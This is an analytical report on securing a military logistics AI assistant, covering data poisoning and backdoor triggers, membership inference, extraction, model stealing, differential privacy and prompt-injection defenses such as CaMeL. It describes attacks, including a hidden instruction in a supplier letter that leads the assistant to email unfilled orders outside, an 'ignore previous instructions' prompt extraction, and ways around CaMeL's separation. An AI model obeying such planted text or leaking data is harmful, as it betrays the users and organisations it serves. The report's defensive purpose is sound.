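The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and calls itself the first major model hub to do so. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting it. These signatures mainly serve to verify that a model has not changed since it was signed. In September 2025,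 CoSAI still described signed provenance as a feature for future releases of the tool.

### The assistant passes every check

Suppose a clerk plants 250 records in the maintenance system, each recommending an unsuitable pump when a certain generator part number appears. A supply officer approves the dataset without noticing them, and the contractor fine-tunes the model on it.

Call the original weights W₀, the approved dataset D and the finished weights W₁. Fine-tuning is a procedure F that produces W₁ = F(W₀, D). If H is the hash function, the records and checks look like this:

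1. The supplier signed H(W₀), and the contractor's download matches it.
2. The supply officer signed H(D), and the training script confirms that D hasn't changed.
3. The contractor signs H(W₁), along with a statement that it made W₁ from W₀ and D.
4. The depot's server loads W₁ only after confirming that its hash matches.

The assistant passes every check and still recommends the wrong pump. A matching hash proves that W₁ is the model the contractor signed, but not that D was safe to train on. The supplier's signature doesn't cover the finished model, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. If the contractor skipped the third step, nobody could trace the assistant back to the model the supplier released.

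The signed records are much more useful once someone discovers the problem. If a mechanic reports the pump and an investigator finds the planted data, the command can look up who approved D and which models used it, then withdraw those models and return to an earlier version. Without the signed records, it might have to suspect every model it owned.

Reading some of the data before approval would also help, because fine-tuning sets are far smaller than web collections. If 250 of 50,000 records are bad, a random sample of 1,000 has a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one. The reviewer still has to recognize a bad record, so it should be somebody who knows generators.

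### AI bills of materials

A signed statement about W₀ and D is a small provenance record, and an AI bill of materials is a larger one that covers the whole product. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, to be added to those for an ordinary software bill of materials. The elements fall into seven clusters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The United States took part through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but the guidance is voluntary, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes. CISA had already said in 2023 that software bills of materials should include AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

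Whether the guidance is followed is harder to establish than what it says. In April 2025, Kressel and colleagues wrote that even ordinary software bills of materials were not in widespread use. DoD wants one in the evidence for each model "when applicable", which allows some models to be submitted without one.

A bill of materials is most useful when a component turns out to be bad. If researchers discover that someone poisoned a public dataset in March, an agency with good records can quickly find its affected models. But nobody can tell from the entry "Wikipedia, March copy" which articles were altered. A supplier may also omit components, and a customer who sees only the finished weights is unlikely to notice.

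### How well can testers find a backdoor?

No current method can show that an arbitrary model has no backdoor. Some methods look for suspicious inputs or unusual activity inside the model, and others try to remove a backdoor through further training. Both kinds tend to work best against attacks like those their designers anticipated, as one would expect from the result on backdoors in NIST's taxonomy.

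Guessing the trigger is impractical if it could be any phrase. Three words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 give a trillion combinations, which would take more than 30 years to test at a thousand per second. Trying similar phrases may not help, because they generally failed to activate the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, however, an approximate version of the trigger produced part of the effect.

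Testers are more likely to find a backdoor when they can list likely triggers. Repeating the same questions under different names, including Michael, would have quickly exposed the German backdoor, which tests without names would have missed. The command could ask the assistant 200 maintenance questions, each with 500 different part numbers, depots and supplier names, and look for answers that change without a good reason. Software can generate and compare the resulting 100,000 answers.

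Weaker backdoors take many questions to detect. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the trigger raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 7 percent to 16 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a tester needs roughly 190 answers with the trigger and 190 without it. If the tester tries 500 candidate triggers, about 25 harmless ones would also seem suspicious by chance and need retesting with new questions.

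The command can't count on further training with clean data to remove a backdoor from a model it bought. Souly and colleagues found that such training slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They also cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to survive later training in larger models.

### What to demand from a vendor that won't disclose its data

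Many vendors treat their training data as a trade secret, and the command can't force a large company to publish it. DoD nevertheless wants an authorization package to include a model's acquisition source, "training background", scan results and security test results. It does not specify how detailed the training background must be, and it acknowledges that no single standard of evidence suits every model. The command could ask for these things without seeing the data itself:

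- a signed list of the types and sources of data, the dates of collection and the filters the vendor applied, as evidence for SR-4
- an independent assessor's signed report after examining the data on the vendor's premises
- results from backdoor tests that the command chose, run on the exact version it will receive
- a promise under SR-8 (Notification Agreements) to report any compromise of the model or its data, with a deadline
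- signed weights in a format that can't run code, and advance notice of new versions

The signed list would also help the command comply with the ban on certain foreign AI. The independent report is probably the hardest to get, and even a diligent assessor could miss 250 poisoned documents among millions. The notification promise requires little effort from the vendor and may be more useful, since the vendor is likely to hear of a poisoned source long before the depot does.

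If the vendor refuses most of this, the official can reject the model, or accept it and record the gap in the plan of action and milestones. The official could also choose a model whose developer has published its training data, though the assistant might then give worse answers.

The command has much more power over the contractor that fine-tunes the model, because the repair records belong to the government. It can insist on seeing every record the contractor uses and keeping a signed copy of the complete dataset. It can also require backdoor tests on the model trained on all the depots' records together, since tests on each depot's records alone could miss the effect Clarke and colleagues found.

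## Can a model trained on classified or sensitive data be kept from revealing it?

Once fine-tuned on repair records, the assistant may reveal them to people who shouldn't see them, even if every record is genuine. Nobody can currently guarantee that a model trained on a particular fact won't reveal it. The surest protection is to leave the fact out of the training data.

### Membership inference

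An adversary with a real and a forged version of a readiness report could use membership inference to find out which one the model trained on, and so which is real. Shokri and colleagues demonstrated the attack in 2017 on classifiers built with commercial cloud services. For models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94 percent on Google's service and 74 percent on Amazon's, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

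Language models are harder targets. The strongest test is in Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, who trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights to run an attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a dataset, so that about half of them have seen any given record. The attacker then measures the error, or loss ℓ, that each reference model makes on the record, and asks which group the target model's loss resembles:

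Λ = p(ℓ | record in the training data) / p(ℓ | record not in it)

Suppose the loss on a record averages 2.0 in models trained on it and 2.3 in models that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.05, the likelihood ratio Λ is e³, or about 20, which is good evidence that the target was trained on the record.

Hayes and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen training record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. When the models were trained on their data only once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model of 85 million weights and 0.553 for one of about a billion, though it didn't fall steadily with size.

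The logistics assistant may be more exposed than these figures suggest. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. Records seen later in training also tended to be more at risk. A contractor fine-tuning on a small set of repair records will probably make several passes through them, and fine-tuning comes at the end of training.

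### Why the false-positive rate matters

An average such as the AUC can hide a serious leak. If an attack identified 1 percent of the training records with certainty and guessed about the rest, its AUC would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate (the share of training records the attack finds) at a fixed, low false-positive rate (the share of other records it wrongly flags). Suppose an adversary has 100,000 candidate records, of which 100 were in the training data. An attack that finds half of those 100 but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others returns 50 training records and about 10,000 false positives. An attack that finds only 5 percent but wrongly flags 0.01 percent returns 5 training records and about 10 false positives, few enough for an analyst to check.

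Hiding a model's word probabilities from users doesn't reliably prevent them from identifying records it was trained on. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack, PETAL, that needs only the text of the model's answers. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, it identified about as many training records as attacks that use the probabilities. Part of the evidence is weak because one of the two test collections, WikiMIA, separates training text from outside text by date. Hayes and colleagues warn that such tests may detect differences in writing between periods instead of whether a text was in the training data.

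An assessor can avoid that mistake by having the contractor hold back a random sample of repair records from the same years. The sample has to be large enough to measure a low false-positive rate. For example, 200 records are too few to measure a rate of 0.1 percent, because even one false alarm is 0.5 percent. With 10,000 records, a rate of 0.1 percent corresponds to ten false alarms.

### Getting the text itself

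Extraction is worse for the command because the attacker doesn't need to have the record already. The model may learn the exact sequence of tokens in a distinctive or repeated passage. If it gives each of the next 20 tokens a probability of 0.9, it will produce all 20 about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰), and an attacker who asks 20 times has a better than 90 percent chance of seeing them at least once. If the probability were 0.1 per token, the chance on each try would be one in 10²⁰.

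In 2021, Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability. They confirmed that 604 came from its training data, including one person's contact details. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to print training text by asking it to repeat a single word forever. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200, even though OpenAI had trained the model to act as a chat assistant rather than continue web pages.

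Larger models can memorize much more. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, had memorized 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. That book probably appears in the training data many times, so the figure is a poor guide to whether a model would memorize a repair record that appears once. But some of the GPT-2 passages came from a single document, so rarity alone doesn't protect a record.

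Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could tell that a record was in the training data and how easily they could extract its text. An assessor therefore has to test for membership inference and extraction separately.

### Model inversion

With model inversion, the attacker works backward from a model's answers to an input that would produce them. For an image classifier, the attacker starts with a gray picture and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the model's confidence in one label, y:

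x* = the input x that maximizes log p(y | x) − λR(x)

where R is a penalty on pictures that don't look natural. Fredrikson and colleagues did this to a face-recognition model in 2015, starting from nothing but a person's name. Skilled crowd workers could then use the recovered picture to choose the right person from a lineup with 95 percent accuracy.

The result is usually a typical example of the label rather than an actual training picture. It is still revealing when all the pictures under a label show the same face. It could also matter for the drone classifier if one of its labels were a vehicle whose shape was still secret, though it matters less for a label such as "truck".

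### Copying the model

A simple model can be easy to copy with queries alone. If the linear vehicle classifier with 1,000 inputs reports a probability p computed in the standard way (logistic regression), then

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

An attacker can find b by sending the model an input of all zeros. An input with a single 1 and 999 zeros reveals one weight after the attacker subtracts b. Copying the whole model takes 1,001 queries, though rounding the probabilities would make the copy less exact.

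A large language model has far too many layers for this, but its last layer has a similar weakness. That layer might turn an internal list of 2,000 numbers into a score for each of 100,000 tokens. The score lists can then vary in only 2,000 independent directions, however many answers an attacker collects, so counting those directions reveals the width of the layer. Carlini and colleagues used this weakness in a 2024 attack on commercial models, which was less crude than distillation and cost under $20 per model in the cheapest cases.

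Stealing the weights file gives the attacker all of this at once. It also removes every limit on the other attacks, because the attacker can run the model on a private computer where nobody counts or logs the questions. The file's size offers some protection. A model with 8 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, while a long written answer is only a few kilobytes. If the server can send out no more than 1 gigabyte a day, the theft takes at least 16 days, which gives the command's monitoring staff a reasonable chance to notice.

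### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure, usually set far below one divided by the number of records.

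The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that the record was in the training data. If it was, the left side is the attacker's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. Ignoring δ, the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. For a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the limits are:

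| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 percent |
| 2 | 0.74 percent |
| 4 | 5.5 percent |
| 8 | 99.97 percent |

At ε = 8 the formula gives a meaningless 298 percent. The figure in the table comes from swapping D and D′ in the definition and is no more useful. A vendor that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε therefore says very little about how much protection it offers.

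These limits apply to the best possible attack, and real attacks usually do much worse. Training with ε = 8 may still help in practice, but the official would be relying on tests rather than the proof.

The bigger problem for a military user is that differential privacy's guarantee covers one record. If ten repair records show a shortage of pumps, the limit for all ten together uses 10ε, so ε = 2 becomes 20 and the protection effectively disappears. The model is supposed to learn patterns that many records share, such as a unit's lack of spare parts. Differential privacy therefore suits a hospital, whose secrets mostly concern individual patients, better than it suits a depot.

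### What it costs

The usual method, called DP-SGD, changes how training updates the model's weights. For each batch, the software computes an adjustment for each record, shrinks any adjustment above a set size, adds them up, and adds enough random noise to hide any single record's contribution. The noise also hides what the model could have learned from a fault that one mechanic recorded only once, even though another mechanic may need that information.

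Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how much performance a language model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy from the start. It has a billion weights and a privacy guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google prompted it with the openings of training passages and detected no memorized continuations. But it correctly answered about 11 percent of the questions on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with about 40 percent for an ordinary Google model of similar size. Google compared its overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

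Fine-tuning an existing model privately reduces accuracy less. Yu and colleagues reported in 2022 that RoBERTa-Large scored 87.8 percent on a test of sentence reasoning after private fine-tuning, compared with 90.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. But their ε of 6.7 still allows an attacker a true-positive rate of up to about 81 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data, not whatever the original model had already memorized.

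### Which controls protect the file, and which the answers?

SP 800-53 has controls relevant to all of this, though the baselines leave out several. The most important difference among the controls is whether they protect the stored files or limit what people can learn by using the model.

| Control | Use on the logistics assistant | Protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest | Encrypt the weights and repair records in storage | Files | The server has to decrypt the weights to run the model |
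| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | Limit outgoing traffic and test for leaks | Files and answers | A secret can fit in one sentence |
| AC-23, Data Mining Protection | Limit how many questions each user can ask | Answers | An attacker can use many accounts |
| AU-2, Event Logging | Record who opened the files and who asked what | Files and answers | It works after the event |
| SI-12(2), Minimize Personally Identifiable Information in Testing, Training and Research | Remove personal details before training | Files and answers | It covers only personal data |
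| SI-15, Information Output Filtering | Block answers that contain listed sensitive text | Answers | A paraphrase may get through |
| SI-19(6), Differential Privacy | Add noise during training | Files and answers | It covers only personal data, one record at a time |

Query limits are much better at preventing copying than leaks. If copying the assistant's behavior took a million questions and each user could ask 200 a day, an attacker with 10 accounts would need 500 days. But a single question can cause a leak, such as when a mechanic asks which units are waiting for pumps.

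SI-12(2) and SI-19(6) also fit defense data poorly, because they are written for personal information and a list of broken trucks contains none. The command can apply the same techniques to its own secrets, but it would have to write that into the security plan.

NIST assumes in its overlay outline that exfiltration may do less harm during development, when ordinary IT methods may prevent it. That seems too optimistic here, since the contractor holds the raw records during development. NIST also suggests a useful test in the outline, checking whether an attacker who supplies some information can get more of the training data back. An assessor could give the assistant the first half of each of 500 real records and count how many it completes correctly. The overlay doesn't link SC-7(10) to data extraction (NISTAML.038), the attack this test would measure, because the overlay is for predictive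 AI.

DoD's tailoring guide omits SC-7(10), which covers preventing exfiltration. It lists AC-23, on data mining protection, only for development, although outsiders are more likely to query the system once it is in service. The guide assigns SC-28, on protecting information at rest, to both the infrastructure and the model during development, but only to the infrastructure afterward.

### Are the weights classified?

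Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon was planning to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relies on reporting by MIT Technology Review. A copy of the model would go into an accredited data center. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see the data only rarely and with a clearance. At the time, models on classified networks could process classified documents but were not trained on them. The department planned to try training on unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images.

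Public reports don't make clear whether training on classified data has begun. The May agreements described in *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Associated Press, 2026) are for using AI companies' models, which doesn't require training them on classified data.

The plan makes it important to know whether weights take on the classification of their training data. DoD's guide does not address differences between classification levels, except to refer systems that handle Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of closely held intelligence, to existing policies. The nearest general rule is in Executive Order 13526, which the guide cites and which requires anyone who restates classified information or generates it "in new form" to carry over its markings. Weights that can reproduce a Secret report fit that description reasonably well, but weights that have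 only become better at recognizing tanks may not. Nobody can inspect a model's billions of weights and show which case applies.

The cautious policy is to classify the weights, and by default the answers, at the highest level found in the training data. This follows from the extraction results, since a thief can query a stolen copy indefinitely. But the agency then can't deploy the model where it may be most useful. For example, a classifier trained on Secret pictures would make every drone that carries it a Secret device, which is a problem because some drones get shot down. An agency could ask a classification authority to approve a lower level after extraction tests, but a clean result shows only that those testers failed to extract anything. Differential privacy doesn't close this gap, because it doesn't protect a fact that many records share.

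Giving the whole model a single classification level doesn't settle who may use it. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole Defense Department shared one model, staff could get information they weren't cleared to see. Suppose 300 analysts may read one program's files, 300 may read another's, and 40 are in both groups. A model trained on both sets of files can safely serve only those 40.

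### When harmless records add up to a secret

Aggregation can also raise a model's classification level above that of any of its training data. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. DoD wants this risk considered in data security plans, with classification authorities and data owners involved in the discussion.

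Aggregation was a problem long before language models, but they make it harder to control. A blog post hosted by Canisius University points out that earlier systems for drawing inferences from defense data used a limited set of human-written rules, so someone could check that the rules wouldn't produce classified conclusions. Nobody can list what a language model might infer from reports of troop movements, sensor readings for the same area and dates, and technical documents. The argument seems right, though the post offers no measurements.

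Accidents are also harder to clean up. If someone puts a Secret message in an unclassified email system, IR-9 (Information Spillage Response) requires the organization to isolate the system and remove the message. If the message was in the assistant's training data, the only sure way to remove it is to retrain from an earlier copy of the weights without the message. DoD's list for deployed systems assigns IR-9 only to the infrastructure, so a team that followed the list could delete the file without retraining the model.

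### Looking it up instead of learning it

The alternative is to keep sensitive facts out of the weights and have the assistant look them up. This is called retrieval, and the assistant already does it with manuals and letters. With access checks for each user, it works like this:

1. The mechanic logs in, and the search software looks up what that person may read.
2. The software searches only those documents.
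3. It passes the relevant passages to the model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, and the system logs which documents it used.

The model can't reveal a document it never received, so ordinary software has to check what the user is allowed to see when it fetches documents. If the software fetched everything and relied on the system prompt to make the model withhold some of it, a persistent user might well persuade the model to reveal it.

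Assessors know how to test this kind of access check under AC-3. They can log in as someone without permission and ask for the restricted information. The command can also withdraw a document in minutes. All 1,000 analysts in the earlier example could use the same model, each with their own files.

Retrieval also makes it easier to change suppliers. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael wants several models because the leading one may change every month. An agency that kept its facts in a document store could connect the store to a new model, while one that had trained them into the old model would have to pay for the training again and make sure every copy of the old weights was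 deleted.

Access checks depend on correct labels, and old document stores often contain many wrong ones. A user may also combine several permitted documents into an answer that ought to be classified. Most search systems store each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which engineers may mistake for harmless data. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker with access to the software that produces these numbers could exactly reconstruct 92 percent of 32-token passages from them, so the index needs the same protection as the documents. Retrieval also doesn't prevent leaks caused by instructions hidden in a document that the user is allowed to read.

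Some agencies will still want to train models on sensitive data, because a model doesn't learn to interpret radar images or follow a depot's shorthand by looking up reports. Companies sell ways around the problem. Nicolas Chaillan, whose company Ask Sage sells an AI platform to the military, put the market for helping the government use AI securely at about $2 billion (Fortune, 2026).

The logistics command could reasonably combine the two methods. The contractor would fine-tune the model on repair records without unit names, dates and quantities, to teach it how mechanics describe faults. The full records would stay in the document store, behind the access checks. Someone who knows the depot should still read a sample of the edited records, because an unusual run of orders for desert air filters can suggest where a unit is going even without its name.

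## Can least privilege and information-flow controls contain prompt injection?

Keeping the full repair records in a document store lets the command check who reads them. But the store also holds letters from outsiders, which the assistant reads too. Nobody can yet stop a language model from sometimes following instructions in such a letter, but the command can limit the consequences. Ordinary access controls are more useful for that than against poisoned training data.

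### Why SQL injection is a poor comparison

Engineers fixed SQL injection by sending the database the query before the user's input. The application first sends a query with a gap in it, such as "find the part whose name is ___", and the database parses it before receiving the name. However clever the attacker is, the database treats a delete command typed into the name field as a name to search for.

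A language model has no such first stage, because it receives its instructions and the supplier's letter together. The markers that developers put around the letter are also tokens, and the model tends to favor the system prompt only because it was trained on examples of doing so.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix. He writes that prompt injection may never have one.

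Under SI-3(8), NIST's January 2026 overlay outline says that software taking in data should parse the input for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". The outline covers only predictive AI, and the advice is sound for a model that reads generator sensors, since a temperature field should never contain a command. The advice works less well for NIST's other use case, screening resumes. David C's example of prompt injection is a resume with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The instruction is in plain English, with no system command, so a parser would miss it. An agency that screened resumes with a language model could therefore follow NIST's draft advice and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

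David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority can trick into using its authority on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The designer should therefore assume that an attacker who can get text in front of the model has direct access to its tools. For the logistics assistant, that means assuming the attacker can search the document store and send mail.

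### What a hostile letter does

In a direct injection, the user is the attacker. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. Liu told it to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was written at the start of the document above. A mechanic could try this on the assistant but would gain little if the search software already limits the assistant to documents the mechanic may read.

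Indirect injection is the bigger worry. Suppose a supplier's letter about pump seals also contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to email the depot's unfilled orders to an outside address "for warranty purposes". A mechanic asks about a leaking pump, and the search software retrieves the letter. The assistant looks up the unfilled orders, emails them, and then answers the pump question correctly, so the mechanic has no reason to suspect anything.

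Agents can also use prompt injection against each other. FDD cites reports of deployed agents doing this, for example to make other agents delete their own accounts or take part in financial schemes.

### How often hijacking succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Its co-authors include staff of NIST's AI center and the UK AI Security Institute. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

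Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate is a concern when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each hostile letter had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 200 letters would give the attacker a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). However, a supplier writing to a depot would know much less than the participants, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

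Those models date from 2025. Gray Swan, the company that runs the competition, has repeated it through August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Newer models do better on fixed sets of attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each of several models that had no outside protection. The attacks worked 36.1 percent of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. Yet *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own automated attacker consistently got past GPT-5.5's defenses. NIST had similarly found that an earlier Claude model resisted old attacks but did much worse against new ones written for it. A vendor's report of zero successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is secure unless the testers designed their attacks for that model.

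### A narrow identity under AC-6

AC-6 (Least Privilege) can limit what a hijacked model is able to do, though it can't make the model less susceptible to injection. The command could give the assistant its own account, restrict it to documents that the current mechanic may read, and let it send mail only to the supply office and an approved list of suppliers. The mail server would then block a message to a stranger even if the model followed the letter's hidden instruction to send one.

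NIST's outline and the agent guide that NSA co-wrote both suggest a separate identity for each agent, though neither is binding. IA-9, a control in the catalogue, requires services and applications to identify themselves to each other, but no NIST baseline includes it.

The assistant should act under its own identity but with no more access than the mechanic it is helping. If it borrowed the mechanic's login, no one could tell from the log which of them had acted. With only its own account, it would need access to everything any mechanic might ask about.

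FDD would go further and write "least agency" into federal procurement, so that an agent gets only the autonomy its task requires. It attributes most agent failures to what the owner allowed the agent to do, and a minority to the model. It wants designers to start with the outcomes they can't accept and build systems that prevent them. At the depot, the worst outcome is probably the list of unfilled orders reaching an adversary. The simplest way to prevent a leak by email is to remove the agent's access to outside email and have a supply officer forward the orders.

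If the assistant keeps that ability, AC-6 can't block attacks that use it. In the tests in *Bounded Agents* (2026), 14 of the failures that remained after restricting an agent's permissions (78 percent) involved attacks that needed the same kind of action as the user's real task. For example, an assistant allowed to order pumps from a supplier can also order the wrong ones. A list of approved addresses doesn't help if the supplier is the attacker, because its address is already on the list.

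David C relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a supplier's letter, the assistant could do only what the supplier could, which doesn't include reading repair records. AC-6 alone is an awkward way to enforce this rule, because permissions normally belong to an account and don't change with what the account has read.

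### Labels that follow the text under AC-4

AC-4 (Information Flow Enforcement) is a better fit. It requires a system to enforce approved rules about where information may go, and it is in NIST's moderate baseline. An enhancement, AC-4(1), bases flow decisions on labels attached to the information, but no NIST baseline includes it.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, explain a labeling scheme that would work for the assistant. Each piece of data gets two labels: whether it is trusted, and who may read it. When the system combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it was, and only people who could read every part may read the result. For example:

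| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled orders | Yes | Mechanics, supply office |
| Supplier's letter | No | Mechanics, supply office, supplier |
| Anything based on both | No | Mechanics, supply office |

Two rules then limit what the assistant can do. It may take an important action, such as placing an order, only if everything that influenced the decision was trusted. It may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. Following the hidden instruction to send unfilled orders to the supplier would break both rules, even though the supplier is on the approved list. The rules therefore block the action without needing a filter to recognize the instruction as hostile.

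In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a policy of this kind brought the attack success rate below 1 percent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections.

The labels depend on the judgment of the people who assign them, and a false record from a depot clerk would count as trusted. Labels also quickly become too restrictive in practice, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes. Once the assistant has read a single letter, everything it then does in that conversation is untrusted and it can't order anything, so an assistant that reads letters all day would be nearly useless.

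### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) builds on an idea of Willison's and avoids this by using two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works. Suppose a mechanic asks the assistant to find the replacement pump in a supplier's bulletin and order one.

1. A privileged model reads the mechanic's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It never sees the bulletin. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

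```
bulletin = search_letters("replacement pump")
part = ask_reader("Which pump replaces it?", bulletin, PartNumber)
place_order("approved supplier", part, quantity=1)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and makes the tool calls.
3. At the second line, the interpreter gives the bulletin to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and has to return an answer in a fixed format, here a part number.
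4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model doesn't see the answer either.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

If the bulletin contains an instruction to email the unfilled orders, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send mail. The program has no line of code that sends records, and the bulletin's text can't add one.

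The bulletin can still supply the wrong part number. The command could write a policy that accepts only pumps listed for that generator. A policy that refused every value from an outside letter would be safer, but then the assistant couldn't do what the mechanic asked.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's protection holds up well in tests, though it completes fewer tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an early completion rate of 67 percent on AgentDojo's tasks. Later reruns with other models and settings produced lower rates. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, found that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw finished 59.

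Some of the security may also come from the agent failing to finish its task. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports that CaMeL, running on MiniMax-M2.7, usually looked up the information and then stopped before doing what the user wanted. If an agent stops before sending any email, an attack that tries to redirect the email counts as blocked.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered success on a set of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran it without any security policies, so a strict set of policies could lower success further. They also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes its program before seeing any results. A command with a dozen old parts databases would need to plan for that work.

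Agents that work by looking at a screen are harder to protect this way because they normally decide each click after seeing the last result. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out branches for everything it might encounter. This design kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

### Ways around the separation

An attacker who can't add a step to the program may still choose which of its existing steps run, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent, following a legitimate instruction to close cookie notices, clicked through to the attacker's site. At the depot, a program might include the instruction "if the bulletin reports a recall, order replacements for every unit". A supplier that wants to sell pumps could trigger that order by reporting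 a false recall.

Two models without tags aren't enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a case in which the planner asks the quarantined model to draft a reply. An injection makes that model quote private notes in the draft, and the program sends it as planned. Tags let the system catch this, but they can miss what an outsider learns from which branch the program took. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that contacts an outside server once for each unit of a secret number, so anyone who can read the server's log can learn the number by counting the visits. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to prevent such leaks.

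The separation can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave one agent a database and a second agent mail and messaging tools, and had a third coordinate them. All three ran CaMeL. The user asked them to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database passed through the database agent and the coordinator as harmless data. The coordinator then put the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent messaged Julie and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

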